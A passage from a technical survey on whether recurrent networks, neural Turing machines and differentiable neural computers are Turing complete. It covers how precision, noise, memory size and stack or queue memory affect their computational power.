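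For a machine with |Q| states and |Γ| symbols, the construction needs 2|Γ| + ⌈log₂ |Q|⌉ + |Q||Γ| + 5 neurons, where the half-brackets mean rounding up. A universal machine with six states and four symbols therefore needs 8 + 3 + 24 + 5 = 40 neurons.

| Neurons | Number | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 2 | 0 or 1 |
| Entry | 23 | 0 or 1 |
| State | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| Readout | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| Temporary tape | 4 | Fractions with unlimited digits |
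| Tape | 2 | Fractions with unlimited digits |

All the unbounded storage is in the last two rows. The other 34 neurons have at most 2³⁴ joint settings, so on their own they could only form a finite automaton. Siegelmann and Sontag draw the same contrast between kinds of neuron. If every neuron outputs only 0 or 1, the network has finitely many states, and a procedure can determine whether a given neuron ever outputs 0. With their clipped neurons and rational numbers, no procedure can determine this for every network, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem.

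Theorem 1 assumes that the tape is already encoded in the neurons when the network starts. Siegelmann and Sontag also covered input that arrives one symbol at a time. They added five neurons that encode a sequence of 0s and 1s as a single number, and eleven that decode the answer at the end.

### Where the slowdown comes from

A network built for one particular Turing machine takes 3T steps to run a computation that takes the machine T steps. The 40-neuron network can run every Turing machine, but it takes O(T⁶) steps. Almost all of the slowdown comes from the small universal machine inside it.

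That machine is from *Four Small Universal Turing Machines* (Neary and Woods, 2009). Neary and Woods wanted as few states and symbols as possible, so their machine imitates other Turing machines indirectly, by running a bi-tag system, a simple set of rules for rewriting a string. At each step, the system deletes one or two symbols from the left end of the string and adds replacements at the right end, so it can reach a symbol in the middle only by moving everything before it to the right end.

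Neary and Woods first convert the original machine into one with a circular tape and a head that moves only clockwise. This machine has to go around the whole tape to simulate one move to the left, so T original steps can take on the order of T² clockwise steps. For each clockwise step, the bi-tag system passes through a string of up to about T symbols, which brings the total to T³. The universal machine's running time is proportional to the square of the number of bi-tag steps, or T⁶, and the network takes only three times as long. Larger universal machines that simulate Turing machines directly take O(T²) time, so a network with more neurons could be much faster.

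These totals count each network step as one, no matter how many digits its numbers have. An ordinary computer takes far longer to add two numbers with a million digits each than to add two short ones.

### How many cells fit into a real number format

Each tape cell is stored as a base-8 digit, which takes three bits. Two bits would be enough to distinguish four symbols, but the third is needed for the gaps between encoded values. In the standard 32-bit number format, the significand (the part that stores the digits) has 24 bits, enough for 8 cells. The 64-bit format has a 53-bit significand, enough for 17. The network uses one number for the tape on each side of the head, so it can store at most 16 cells in the 32-bit format and 34 in the 64-bit format, and only when the head is in the middle.

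A push beyond this limit shifts the lowest digits out of the number. These digits represent the cells farthest from the head, so the network works correctly until the head returns to those cells. If the computer drops the surplus digits, the network then reads zeros, which its readout neurons decode as blanks. The machine continues as if those cells had always been blank.

Software can store longer numbers, but a tape with 1,000 cells on one side of the head requires 3,000 bits, and no fixed number of bits is enough for every computation. Chung and Siegelmann consider unbounded precision impractical, and in the rest of their paper they limit the number of digits and let the number of neurons or a separate memory grow instead.

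### What noise does to the digits

The encoding also requires every digit to be exact. Each pop multiplies the stored number, and any error in it, by 8. An error of 0.0001 is harmless at first, but after four pops it grows to about 0.41, more than three times the gap between neighbouring symbols.

A cleverer encoding cannot avoid the problem. *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by Maass and Orponen, studies systems whose state is a list of numbers within a bounded range, with random noise added at every step. The system must give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Under a mild condition on the smoothness of the noise, the paper proves that such a system can recognise only regular languages, even if the noise is arbitrarily small, the computing time is unlimited and the weights are arbitrary real numbers. With noise,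 states that are very close together lead to nearly the same distribution of outcomes, so the system can reliably tell apart only a finite number of states within a bounded range.

Recurrent networks can still simulate finite automata if the noise never moves a number by more than a small fixed amount. Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language, there is a noise limit below which some recurrent network recognises the language without error.

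Gaussian noise is usually small but has no upper limit, and it restricts what a network can recognise more than bounded noise does. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that a recurrent network with such noise can recognise a language only if, apart from finitely many short strings, the last few symbols determine whether a string belongs to it. The network can recognise the strings that end with 0 but not those that begin with 0, although a finite automaton can easily do both.

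The proof puts a lower limit on how fast the network forgets its starting state. With Gaussian noise, there is some chance at every step that the next state doesn't depend on the previous one. For any two starting states, the difference between the resulting distributions is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − c at every step, where c is a positive constant that depends on the network and the noise. After r steps, the starting state can change the probability of acceptance by at most (1 − c)ʳ. Suppose that c is 0.01 and that the network must recognize whether a string begins with 0, with a probability of at least 0.9 of being right. The first symbol must then change the probability of acceptance by at least 0.8. But 0.99²³ is about 0.79, so after 23 more symbols the first one can no longer make that much difference. With a smaller c, this takes more symbols but still happens.

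The noise theorems matter most for analog hardware. Rounding in a digital computer is not random noise, and a digital network can remember the first symbol indefinitely by keeping a neuron at exactly 0 or 1. But the limit on the number of digits alone prevents a digital network from storing a tape of unlimited length in a fixed set of neurons.

### Smooth neurons and real weights

The clipping function σ has two corners and is flat outside the range from 0 to 1, where gradient descent gets no signal. Trained networks often use the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is smooth everywhere. The sigmoid never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so Siegelmann and Sontag's construction does not carry over directly. They expected that modifications would solve this, and Chung and Siegelmann credit Joe Kilian and Siegelmann with publishing a fully differentiable, Turing-complete recurrent network in 1996. Smoothness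 therefore does not rule out Turing completeness in principle, but the network still needs unlimited digits.

Siegelmann and Sontag restricted their weights to fractions because a network with arbitrary real weights could compute functions that no Turing machine can. Given exponential time, it could compute any function from strings to strings. A proof about such a network would have little relevance to computers, which cannot store an arbitrary real number.

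### Do neural Turing machines inherit the result?

Pérez and colleagues apply Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem to networks with external memory. They note that most early networks for learning algorithms, such as NTMs, extend recurrent networks, "and hence they are Turing complete" in Siegelmann and Sontag's sense. They conclude the same about Stack-RNNs and (De)Queue-RNNs, which are recurrent networks with stacks or queues as memory. They make these remarks in their introduction, but their own theorems are about the transformer and the Neural GPU.

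The inference is sound under its assumptions, because a suitable recurrent controller can do the whole computation without the memory. Suppose an NTM's controller is the 40-neuron network and every weight from the read result to the controller is 0. The exponentials and square roots in the head formulas can produce irrational numbers, but these never reach the controller. The inference assumes that the NTM can keep running after its input ends, that its numbers can have unlimited digits, and that its controller is a recurrent network of a kind the theorems cover. An LSTM controller updates its state by different formulas and would need its own proof.

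But this argument doesn't use the external memory. It would hold even if the memory had only one row, or if the heads could only write zeros. Pérez and colleagues reach the same conclusion for tables, stacks and queues because it depends only on the recurrent network that all three designs contain. The argument therefore doesn't show whether an NTM can use its memory as a tape, as its name suggests and as its designers wanted it to learn to do. If the controller's numbers have a fixed number of digits, the controller is a finite automaton, and any further power has to come from the memory.

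The inference also fails for an NTM with a feedforward controller, one of the two controller types that Graves, Wayne and Danihelka tested. A feedforward controller has no hidden state whose digits could hold a tape, so the NTM does not extend a recurrent network in the required sense.

Turing completeness returns if the memory entries can have unlimited digits, because a feedforward controller can then use a memory row as its hidden state. Consider an NTM with a single memory row of 40 numbers. Every weighting must add up to 1, so both heads always focus entirely on that row, whatever key or shift the controller outputs. At each step, the feedforward controller receives the row from the read head, applies the update formula of the 40-neuron network, erases the row and writes the 40 new values. This works if the erase numbers can be exactly 1 and the controller can output the new values exactly.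 The digits of the memory entries then encode the tape. This NTM is Turing complete with one row, so the proof doesn't need extra rows, and neither does the proof for a recurrent controller.

A memory table does not protect the digits from noise either. Maass and Orponen's theorem allows almost any rule for computing the next state, so it also covers an NTM with a fixed number of rows if its numbers stay within a bounded range and noise affects all of them. Such an NTM can recognise only regular languages.

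Zhuge and colleagues write that recurrent networks, NTMs and DNCs are Turing complete "in the asymptotic sense", but that a particular network with finite precision cannot be, because its memory has a fixed, finite size. They define a network with fixed trained weights as Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some initial memory state makes the network emulate that machine exactly. They conclude that a Turing complete network needs "unbounded effective memory", meaning infinitely many possible memory states.

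Turing completeness requires infinitely many possible memory states, but having them is not sufficient. A pushdown automaton has them too, and it cannot check whether an input is some string written twice in a row. The phrase "in the asymptotic sense" also does not specify what grows. Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem supports the claim for NTMs and DNCs with a suitable recurrent controller if the number of digits grows while the network keeps its size. The theorem does not apply if the number of digits is fixed and the memory gains rows. A proof for that case has to show that one set of weights can find, read and update the right rows however many there are.

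## Counting arguments for memory of fixed size

An NTM or DNC with a fixed number of memory rows and a fixed number of digits of precision is a finite automaton, whatever its weights. The proof only counts configurations, so it applies to the published formulas of both designs without modification. The same count gives an upper limit on how much a particular network can store.

### From bits to a finite automaton

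Let B be the number of bits a network carries from one step to the next. These bits encode the network's whole configuration, but not its trained weights, which stay fixed during a run.

A network whose configuration is stored in B bits has at most 2ᴮ configurations. Its next configuration depends only on the current one and the new input, which has a fixed number of digits and so can take only finitely many values. In principle, a finite automaton could therefore replace the network's formulas. The automaton's table would have a row for each configuration, a column for each input symbol and the next configuration in each cell.

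This limit still holds if the network keeps computing after the input ends. Each configuration then has exactly one next configuration, so the configuration at the end of the input determines whether the network will eventually accept. The automaton's accepting states are the configurations that lead to acceptance. Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026) state the same limit for recurrent models in general in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*

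The limit of 2ᴮ configurations also makes halting decidable, as a similar limit does for a space-bounded Turing machine. A network that has not halted within 2ᴮ steps after its input ends has repeated a configuration and will never halt.

### How many bits each design carries

With p bits per number, H heads and c numbers in the controller's hidden state, an NTM carries

B = p (NW + HN + c)

bits. A DNC with R read heads and one write head carries

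B = p (N² + NW + (R + 3)N + c)

bits, where 3N covers the write weighting, the usages and the precedence weighting. A feedforward controller has c = 0. An LSTM controller carries two numbers for each of its units, so 100 units add 6,400 bits at 32 bits per number.

The N² in the DNC's formula comes from the link matrix. Doubling the number of rows doubles an NTM's total, apart from the controller, but nearly quadruples a DNC's once N is large. The approximation that keeps at most K links per row avoids the quadratic growth. It stores a column number with each link, so the links take at most NK(p + log₂ N) bits if N is a power of 2. The table gives the totals without the controller for rows of 20 numbers, one read head, one write head and 32 bits per number.

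| Rows | NTM | DNC with all links | DNC with at most 8 links per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 90,112 | 622,592 | 138,240 |
| 256 | 180,224 | 2,293,760 | 278,528 |
| 512 | 360,448 | 8,781,824 | 561,152 |

The figures for the full link matrix are valid but very loose upper limits. The controller cannot store arbitrary data in the links, because they depend entirely on where it writes. If each write goes to exactly one row of a 128-row memory, each row has either no predecessor or one of the 127 other rows as its predecessor. Those 128 possibilities amount to 7 bits per row, so the whole matrix holds at most 896 bits of information, although it takes up 524,288 bits. Therefore, although the proven upper limit is much higher for a DNC than for an NTM of the same size, the DNC's actual capacity is probably not much higher.

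### The ceiling for the copying network

The copying experiment in *Neural Turing Machines* shows how far a network's performance can fall below the limit set by its memory size. The network receives a sequence of eight-bit vectors followed by a marker, and then has to reproduce the sequence without further input. If two different sequences left it in the same configuration, it would give the same output for both. There are 2⁸ᴸ sequences of L vectors, so a network that copies all of them needs at least 8L bits of state.

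The memory of 128 rows by 20 numbers holds 81,920 bits at 32 bits per number, a common format for neural networks. That is enough for at most 10,240 vectors of 8 bits each. The two weightings add 8,192 bits, enough for another 1,024 vectors. In practice the limit was 128 vectors, one per row, so the data filled 8 of the 640 bits in each row, or 1.25%.

To reach the ceiling, the controller would have to pack 80 vectors into each row, using every digit of every number, and later unpack them one at a time. Doubling the length that the network can copy would be easier, because a row has room for two vectors if each of its 20 numbers stores one bit. The counting argument proves that no weights allow a network with a feedforward controller to copy every sequence of 11,265 vectors, but it does not prove that any weights come close to that figure.

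### Fitting a bounded tape into a network

A Turing machine with |Q| states, |Γ| symbols and F tape cells has at most |Q| × F × |Γ|ᶠ configurations, where the exponent is the number of cells. A network that simulates the machine step by step needs a different configuration for each of these, and therefore at least

F log₂ |Γ| + log₂ F + log₂ |Q|

bits. For the universal machine with six states and four symbols, this comes to 2F + log₂ F + 2.6. Ten cells need 26 bits. The 81,920 bits in the copying network's memory would be enough for 40,951 cells, and only 18 of those bits would go to the machine's state and head position.

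Chung and Siegelmann prove in their Theorem 3 that a plain recurrent network, with no external memory, can simulate any machine with F cells. If each neuron can hold p tape symbols, the number of neurons is proportional to F/p, and the network takes three steps for each step of the machine. Their proof gives the exact number as

2|Γ| + ⌈log₂ |Q|⌉ + |Q||Γ| + 10f + 11,

where f is F/p rounded up.

The network divides the tape into blocks of p symbols. On each side of the head, one tape neuron holds the nearest 1 to p symbols. The f stack neurons behind it each hold p symbols or are empty. In Chung and Siegelmann's example, p = 4 and the left tape, read outward from the head, is 5, 3, 1, 3, 7, 3, 3, 7, 1, 3, 5. The tape neuron holds 5, 3, 1. The first stack neuron holds the farthest block, 7, 1, 3, 5, and the second holds 3, 7, 3, 3. A row of pointer neurons marks the second stack neuron as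 the last one in use.

When the tape neuron runs out of symbols, the network moves the marked block into it and shifts the pointer back by one. When the tape neuron would hold p + 1 symbols, the network moves the p farthest symbols into the next empty stack neuron and shifts the pointer forward. If the pointer runs off the end, the machine has run out of tape and must halt. Each unit of f accounts for ten neurons: two stack neurons, two pointer neurons and six buffers that hold values during a transfer.

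The small universal machine needs 46 + 10f neurons, or 1,046 for a tape of 1,000 cells with p = 10. The counting argument gives a minimum of 68 neurons, because the machine's configurations require 2,013 bits and a neuron with ten base-8 digits holds 30 bits. A better construction could therefore reduce the number of neurons by a factor of at most about 15, but the number would still be proportional to F/p.

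These neurons are part of the trained network, unlike the rows of an external memory. With 1,046 neurons, the table of weights has about 1.1 million entries. Doubling the tape requires 2,046 neurons and about 4.2 million entries.

### Finite memory outside the controller

The limit also applies when the memory is outside the controller. Zubić and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4 for sequence models that call an external tool with a finite set M of memory states. The tool accepts commands from one finite list and returns observations from another, and a fixed table determines the new memory state and the observation from the current memory state and the command. Any controller that uses such a tool can be replaced by a controller without it that produces exactly the same output and needs at most ⌈log₂ |M|⌉ + O(1) additional bits, where O(1) is a constant that does not depend on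 M.

The proof builds a controller whose state is a pair (s, m), where s is the original controller's state and m is the tool's memory state. When the original controller outputs a symbol, the new one outputs the same symbol and updates s. When the original sends a command, the new controller looks up the tool's response in the table and updates both s and m. The pair therefore always matches the states of the original controller and its tool. For example, a controller with five states and a tool that stores one bit become a single controller with at most ten states, plus any needed to format its output.

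In an NTM, m is the memory and the weightings, the command is the control numbers, and the observation is the read result. The NTM in the table has 92 control numbers and 20 numbers in each read result, so there are at most 2²⁹⁴⁴ commands and 2⁶⁴⁰ observations. The controllers in the proposition read their whole input before they use the tool, while an NTM uses its memory at every input symbol. The same proof still works because the next pair depends only on the current pair and the new symbol.

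Zubić and colleagues stress that finite memory is not enough to limit what a system can compute if the connection to that memory is unrestricted. Suppose a tool has one bit of memory, and an arbitrary rule sets it based on the whole input. The bit could then record whether the Turing machine described in the input halts, and a trivial controller could read off an answer that no Turing machine can compute. The proposition excludes this by requiring the tool to process the input one symbol at a time with finitely many states.

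The paper also uses counting to find the memory needed to compare two strings. The input has the form u#v, where u and v have n bits each, and the controller must report whether they are equal. As with the nested brackets, a controller without tools needs a different state for each possible u, so it needs at least 2ⁿ states, or n bits of memory. With a feedforward controller, the NTM in the first row of the table cannot correctly compare every pair of strings longer than 90,112 bits. Zubić and colleagues prove that with an unlimited tape, one small controller can compare strings of any length.

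### Rows that grow with the input

The limit changes if the network receives more rows for longer inputs. Complexity theory classifies problems by space, the amount of memory a machine uses as a function of the input length n. *PENCIL* (2025), a paper on how language models can reason with less memory, defines space as the greatest length of the state that a computation needs to continue. For a Turing machine, that state includes the non-blank part of the tape and the head's position.

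A Turing machine can simulate a network with B bits of state by writing those bits on its tape and computing the formulas, including the rounding, one number at a time. It needs space proportional to B, plus some working space. If p and W stay fixed, this gives the following upper limits.

| Number of rows for input length n | NTM | DNC with all links |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Regular languages | Regular languages |
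| Proportional to log n | Space proportional to log n | Space proportional to (log n)² |
| Proportional to n | Space proportional to n | Space proportional to n² |
| Any fixed power of n | PSPACE | PSPACE |

PSPACE is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve using space of at most some fixed power of the input length n. If the number of memory rows grows in proportion to n, an NTM recognises only context-sensitive languages. With a full link matrix, the DNC's space limit is n², but it falls to n log n if each row has at most K links. Halting remains decidable in every case in the table, because N is fixed once the input is known.

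The limits for small memories overstate what a network can compute, because a network sees each input symbol only once. A Turing machine with space proportional to log n can normally reread its input, so it can check whether two n-bit strings are equal by storing two positions and comparing the strings bit by bit. A network that reads the input once needs n bits of state for the same check, so a number of memory rows proportional to log n is not enough. This difference disappears when the memory can store the whole input.

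The rule that sets N must also be easy to compute. An NTM can determine whether N is odd by marking one row and moving its head once around the ring. Suppose that, for each input length n, N is odd exactly when the nth Turing machine in some list halts. The network could then report which of these machines halt, but only because the choice of N already encodes the answers.

### What researchers have proved about NTMs and DNCs

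A counting argument shows that an NTM or DNC with fixed memory and precision can do no more than a space-bounded Turing machine. The converse, that it can simulate every such machine if it has enough rows, requires a construction. Chung and Siegelmann write in their introduction that bounded-precision NTMs and DNCs "can simulate space-bounded Turing Machines", and cite the section that contains Theorem 3. But that theorem is about plain recurrent networks, and its proof does not involve read heads, weightings or an external memory.

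Later papers repeat the conclusion without adding a proof. Mali and colleagues write that the two designs "can only process space-bounded TMs" because their memory has a fixed size. A companion paper, *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (Mali, Kifer and colleagues, 2023), introduces the same claim with "it has been shown", but for it cites only the papers that introduced the NTM and the DNC, which contain no such proof.

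The survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) instead calls both designs Turing complete if they have enough time steps and "sufficient memory size". The memory condition agrees with the counting argument, because a memory that is sufficient for every computation cannot have a fixed size. But the claim also depends on the unstated assumption that the network can use whatever memory it has.

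Theorem 3 applies to an NTM trivially, as Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem does, because a recurrent controller can ignore the external memory. A longer tape then requires a controller with more weights, which an external memory should make unnecessary. A more useful theorem would keep the weights and row width fixed and prove that an NTM or DNC with N rows can simulate every machine whose tape length is proportional to N. No published construction appears to do this with the actual formulas of either design.

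Some recent work comes close. Leon (2026), in *Modular Neural Computer*, sets the weights of a network with a fixed external memory by hand so that it executes an algorithm exactly. The examples find the smallest number in an array, sort an array and run A* search, which finds shortest paths. Reads and writes are soft in form, but a cell at the wrong address receives only e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the right one, which standard number formats round to 0. However, Leon's heads receive a cell's address as a number, while an NTM's heads shift or search by content. The three examples are also not a general simulation of Turing machines. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes software that turns the rules of any Turing machine into the weights of a working network, but it builds only recurrent networks and transformers.

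A proof for the NTM looks feasible if its numbers are rounded as they are on a computer. Each row could store one tape symbol, with both heads on the same row and the gate g at 0 so that content search doesn't affect them. To write, the controller would set the erase numbers to 1 and add the code of the new symbol. To move, it would put all the shift weighting on a shift of one row forward or back and write nothing, and the read head would return the symbol in the new row. The controller would only have to store the machine's state and the stage of the current step. The same weights would work for any N, with one marked row to show where the tape ends.

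In exact arithmetic, the usual formulas for the gate, the erase numbers and the shift weighting never give exactly 0 or 1. In the 32-bit format, however, the sigmoid of 200 rounds to exactly 1 and the sigmoid of −200 to exactly 0. A full proof would have to specify the rounding rules and check every formula under them.

The DNC would need a different method because it has no shifts, and its temporal links cannot keep a tape's cells in order, since rewriting a row deletes that row's links. The controller could instead write an address into each row and find the row again by content search. If 18 of a row's 20 numbers hold the address, each as 1 or −1, the addresses can distinguish 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rows. Adding more rows would eventually require wider rows or more possible values for each number, so this method would not let N grow without limit while everything else stays fixed.

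### Physical computers are finite too

One possible objection to the counting argument is that it also applies to ordinary computers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of working memory has about 128 billion bits, so by the same reasoning it is a finite automaton. Yet people call ordinary computers and programming languages Turing complete, and they don't conclude from a laptop's finite memory that it can't run general programs.

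The objection is right that finite size alone does not make an NTM inferior to an ordinary computer, and that the label "finite automaton" means little at this scale. The procedure for deciding whether a network halts may take 2ᴮ steps, which is about 10²⁷¹²⁶ for B = 90,112, so nobody could carry it out. The table that would replace the network's formulas has at least one row for each configuration, while the copying network has only 17,162 weights.

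But the count still shows how computing power depends on memory. A network that already uses all its bits needs twice as many bits to copy twice as many arbitrary vectors, whatever its weights or training method. Similarly, in Theorem 3, the number of neurons in a plain recurrent network grows in proportion to the length of the tape. More memory also allows machines to solve new problems, not only handle longer inputs. By the space hierarchy theorem, Turing machines with space proportional to n², where n is the input length, can solve problems that are impossible in space proportional to n.

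The comparison with a laptop also suggests a better test of an external memory. People treat ordinary computers as Turing complete because the same program can run on a machine with more memory, so the test for an NTM or DNC is whether the same weights still work, and can do more, when N increases. Graves and colleagues trained a DNC with 256 rows to follow paths through graphs, then varied the number of rows and the number of connections in the graph without retraining it. The number of rows it needed rose with the number of connections, which fits their finding that it stored each connection in a separate row.

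## Constructions with stacks and tapes that can grow

If a memory can grow during a run, the counting argument no longer applies, because no fixed number of bits covers every run. The computational power a network gains from unlimited memory depends on how it can access the stored data and on whether its reads and writes are exact. Pérez and colleagues write that Turing completeness "often follows" for networks with external memory, because they combine a control unit with an unbounded memory. A pushdown automaton also combines these two parts, but it cannot recognise the language of strings formed by writing any string twice in a row.

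### A recurrent network with two growing stacks

Chung and Siegelmann proved in their Theorem 2 that a recurrent network with bounded precision can simulate any Turing machine if it has two stacks that can grow. The network takes three steps for each step of the machine, as in their Theorem 1. As in Theorem 3, it divides the tape into blocks of p symbols, where p is at least 2, and a tape neuron on each side holds the symbols nearest the head. But the full blocks lie in two stacks outside the network, one for each side of the tape, instead of in a fixed number of stack neurons.

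In Chung and Siegelmann's example, p is 3, the base is 8 and the left tape is (3, 5, 7, 3, 5, 5, 3, 7), with the head on the first symbol. They divide the tape into blocks of three from the far end, so 5, 3, 7 is the bottom block of the stack and 7, 3, 5 is on top of it. The remaining symbols, 3 and 5, go into the tape neuron, whose value is 3/8 + 5/8², or about 0.453.

Chung and Siegelmann call each stack a growing memory module. The network controls it through a pop neuron, which shows the top block, and a push neuron, which is normally 0. Two rules apply after every network step:

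- If the push neuron is above 0, the module adds a neuron with that value to the top of the stack and resets the push neuron to 0.
- If the pop neuron is 0, the module removes the top block and puts the value of the next block into the pop neuron.

Zero can serve as a signal because every symbol has an odd code, so even a block of blanks has a value above 0. When the stack is empty, the pop neuron holds a block of p blanks, so the head never runs out of tape. The formal definition updates the pop neuron only after a pop, but the proof also needs it to hold each newly pushed block. Chung and Siegelmann's illustration of the module supplies this missing rule by showing the pop neuron pointing to the top of the stack.

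### How guard neurons trigger a push or a pop

The network has to detect when a tape neuron is about to run empty or overflow. On each side, a guard neuron stores the number of symbols in the tape neuron, divided by p + 1. In the example, it starts at 2/4. The table shows the left tape over three steps, in which the machine moves left twice without changing any symbols, then replaces the 7 with a 3 and moves right.

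| Machine step | Left tape | Tape neuron | Guard neuron | Stack, top block first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 5 7 3 5 5 3 7 | 3 5 | 2/4 | 7 3 5, then 5 3 7 |
| Left | 5 7 3 5 5 3 7 | 5 | 1/4 | 7 3 5, then 5 3 7 |
| Left | 7 3 5 5 3 7 | 7 3 5 | 3/4 | 5 3 7 |
| Right | 5 3 3 5 5 3 7 | 5 | 1/4 | 3 3 5, then 5 3 7 |

The second move to the left empties the tape neuron, so the network pops 7, 3 and 5 from the stack. The move to the right would leave four symbols in the tape neuron, so the network pushes the farthest three.

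The supplement to Chung and Siegelmann's paper gives the weights for both cases. In the second of the three network steps, the second move to the left lowers the guard neuron from 1/4 to 0. In the same step, a helper neuron switches to 1 to signal that the tape neuron is running empty, and a buffer neuron copies the top block from the pop neuron. In the third step, the tape neuron takes the block from the buffer, the helper neuron raises the guard neuron by 3/4, and the network sets the pop neuron to 0. The module then removes the block from the stack.

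A push works the other way round. The guard neuron is at 3/4 before the move to the right, which raises it to 1. A second helper neuron signals the overflow, and another buffer neuron holds the block to push, 3, 3, 5. In the third step, the push neuron receives this block. The network also subtracts an eighth of the block's value from the tape, which changes 0.5335 in base 8 to 0.5 and leaves only the symbol under the head.

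These additions take 14 neurons: six guard and helper neurons, four buffers and four push and pop neurons. The total is

2|Γ| + ⌈log₂ |Q|⌉ + |Q||Γ| + 19,

or 8 + 3 + 24 + 19 = 54 for the universal machine with six states and four symbols. It does not depend on p or on the length of the tape.

### What stays bounded in the proof

The number of digits stays fixed, but it is slightly higher than the theorem states because a temporary neuron holds p + 1 symbols instead of p just before a push. With p = 3, the longest tape value has four base-8 digits, or 12 bits, and the values of the guard neurons are all multiples of 1/4. Standard 32-bit numbers can represent all these values exactly.

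The modules hold all the unlimited storage. They are not made of ordinary neurons with trained weights, and the theorem assumes their pushing and popping rules. This is a fair assumption for a study of external memory, since the NTM's reading and writing rules are also specified in advance. But the proof does not show that a fixed set of neurons can implement an unlimited stack without such a module, and the counting argument shows that this is impossible at bounded precision.

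The time for each machine step does not depend on how much the stacks hold, because the network updates its 54 neurons and at most the top of each stack. The head has to move more than (k − 1)p cells before it can affect the kth block from the top. The 54-neuron network still needs O(T⁶) steps to simulate an arbitrary machine that runs for T steps, because it uses the same small universal machine as the 40-neuron network. Chung and Siegelmann also state that a bounded-precision network that can add neurons during the run needs only O(T log T) steps if it simulates a faster universal machine with several tapes.

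They argue that the result extends to other recurrent networks with stacks, including the soft stack of Edward Grefenstette and colleagues, which can push or pop a fraction of an item. Their argument is a short sketch in which every push and pop has a strength of exactly 0 or 1. The sketch also contains an error, because the stack pops when the pop neuron is 1, whereas they define it to pop when the neuron is 0. The extension is plausible for a soft stack that can operate as an exact stack, but it does not cover fractional pushes and pops, whose errors need a separate analysis.

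### What each kind of memory makes possible

The table shows what a finite set of rules can do with one exact, unlimited structure of each kind, or with two stacks. Its entries apply when the rules are deterministic and the machine can take extra steps without reading input.

| Memory | Computing power | Steps needed to imitate one Turing machine step |
|---|---|---|
| One stack | Deterministic context-free languages | Impossible in general |
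| Two stacks | Turing complete | A fixed number |
| One queue | Turing complete | One pass through the stored tape |
| One double-ended queue | Turing complete | A fixed number |
| One tape | Turing complete | One |

The second stack helps because it can hold whatever the machine removes from the first. To check abc#abc, for example, a machine can store the first abc on one stack and move it to the other when it reaches the #. This puts a on top, so the machine can compare the stored symbols with the second half in order.

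A third stack adds no computing power, because two stacks already let the machine visit every stored symbol without losing any. Extra memory structures can still save time. *Two heads are better than two tapes* gives a set of strings that a Turing machine can recognise in real time with three tapes but not with two, although one tape is enough if the machine is allowed linear time.

A queue releases its oldest symbol first. A single queue is enough for Turing completeness, although a single stack is not. Baeten and Luttik (2025), in *The Queue Automaton Revisited*, describe this as an old result and note that the model has received little attention. One of their examples is the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which no pushdown automaton can recognise. A queue machine can recognise it by storing a 1 for every a, replacing a 1 with a 2 for every b, and removing a 2 for every c.

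A machine with a queue can imitate a Turing machine by storing the whole tape in the queue, with marks for the head and the end. It repeatedly removes the front symbol and adds it again at the back, changing only the symbols around the head. *On the Boundary between Decidability and Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping* (2017) credits this method to a textbook by Dexter Kozen.

For example, to add one to 1011, the machine starts with the queue 1 0 1 [1] #, where the brackets mark the head and # marks the end of the tape. The machine holds one symbol in its state before returning it to the queue, in case the head has to move left onto it. When the machine reaches [1], it returns the previous 1 as [1] and replaces the old [1] with 0. After one pass, the queue contains 1 0 [1] 0 #, which is the tape after the first step of the addition.

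A stack cannot do this because it can only return a symbol to the top. A simulation with a queue needs a full pass through the queue for every machine step. More queues make the simulation faster but not more powerful. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) uses several levels of queues for speed, and Baeten and Luttik prove that one queue can encode two. *Borel Ranks and Wadge Degrees of Context Free Omega Languages* (2007) shows that two stacks can also imitate a queue.

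A double-ended queue allows pushes and pops at both ends, so it can hold two stacks, one at each end, with their bottoms together and a marker between them. If the marker appears at an end, the stack on that side is empty. Because the machine can access both ends, it avoids the full pass that an ordinary queue needs.

### A neural Turing machine with discrete tapes

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, replaced the NTM's soft reads and writes with tapes on which each head occupies one cell at a time. Their network, the RL-NTM, has an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, the input and memory heads move one cell back, stay or move one cell forward, while the output head stays or moves forward. A discrete move has no gradient, so Zaremba and Sutskever trained the moves by reinforcement learning, which makes successful sequences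 of moves more likely. They trained what the network writes by ordinary gradient descent.

"Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines" calls the RL-NTM "Turing complete in principle" because it can take any number of steps before it produces an output and can in principle use unbounded memory. The paper gives no proof beyond this argument, but the claim is plausible, because a controller with a finite table of rules and an exact, unlimited tape is a Turing machine. The paper also describes the original NTM as "computationally universal", without stating assumptions about precision or memory size.

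A proof would have to deal with the RL-NTM's random moves. The network samples each move from a probability distribution, and Zaremba and Sutskever note that such distributions typically give every action a nonzero probability. If the network makes the right moves with probability 0.999 at each step, its chance of making no errors is about 37% over 1,000 steps and about 1 in 22,000 over 10,000 steps. A simulation of arbitrary length therefore needs a rule that always takes the most probable move, or weights for which the probabilities of wrong moves round to zero. The memory cells also hold real numbers, so a proof at bounded precision has to use a finite set of exact values.

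The claim of Turing completeness depends on unlimited resources, which the experiments did not use. Zaremba and Sutskever capped the number of steps because letting the network run indefinitely without producing an output made training unstable and required too much computation. Only one of their five main tasks gave the network a memory tape. They acknowledge that the RL-NTM "does not exploit Turing completeness", because none of the tasks it solved needs more than linear time.

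Discrete access has an advantage when the memory can grow, because reading one cell can take the same amount of computation however long the tape becomes. A soft read computes a weight for every row, so it takes more computation as the memory grows.

### The neural state Turing machine

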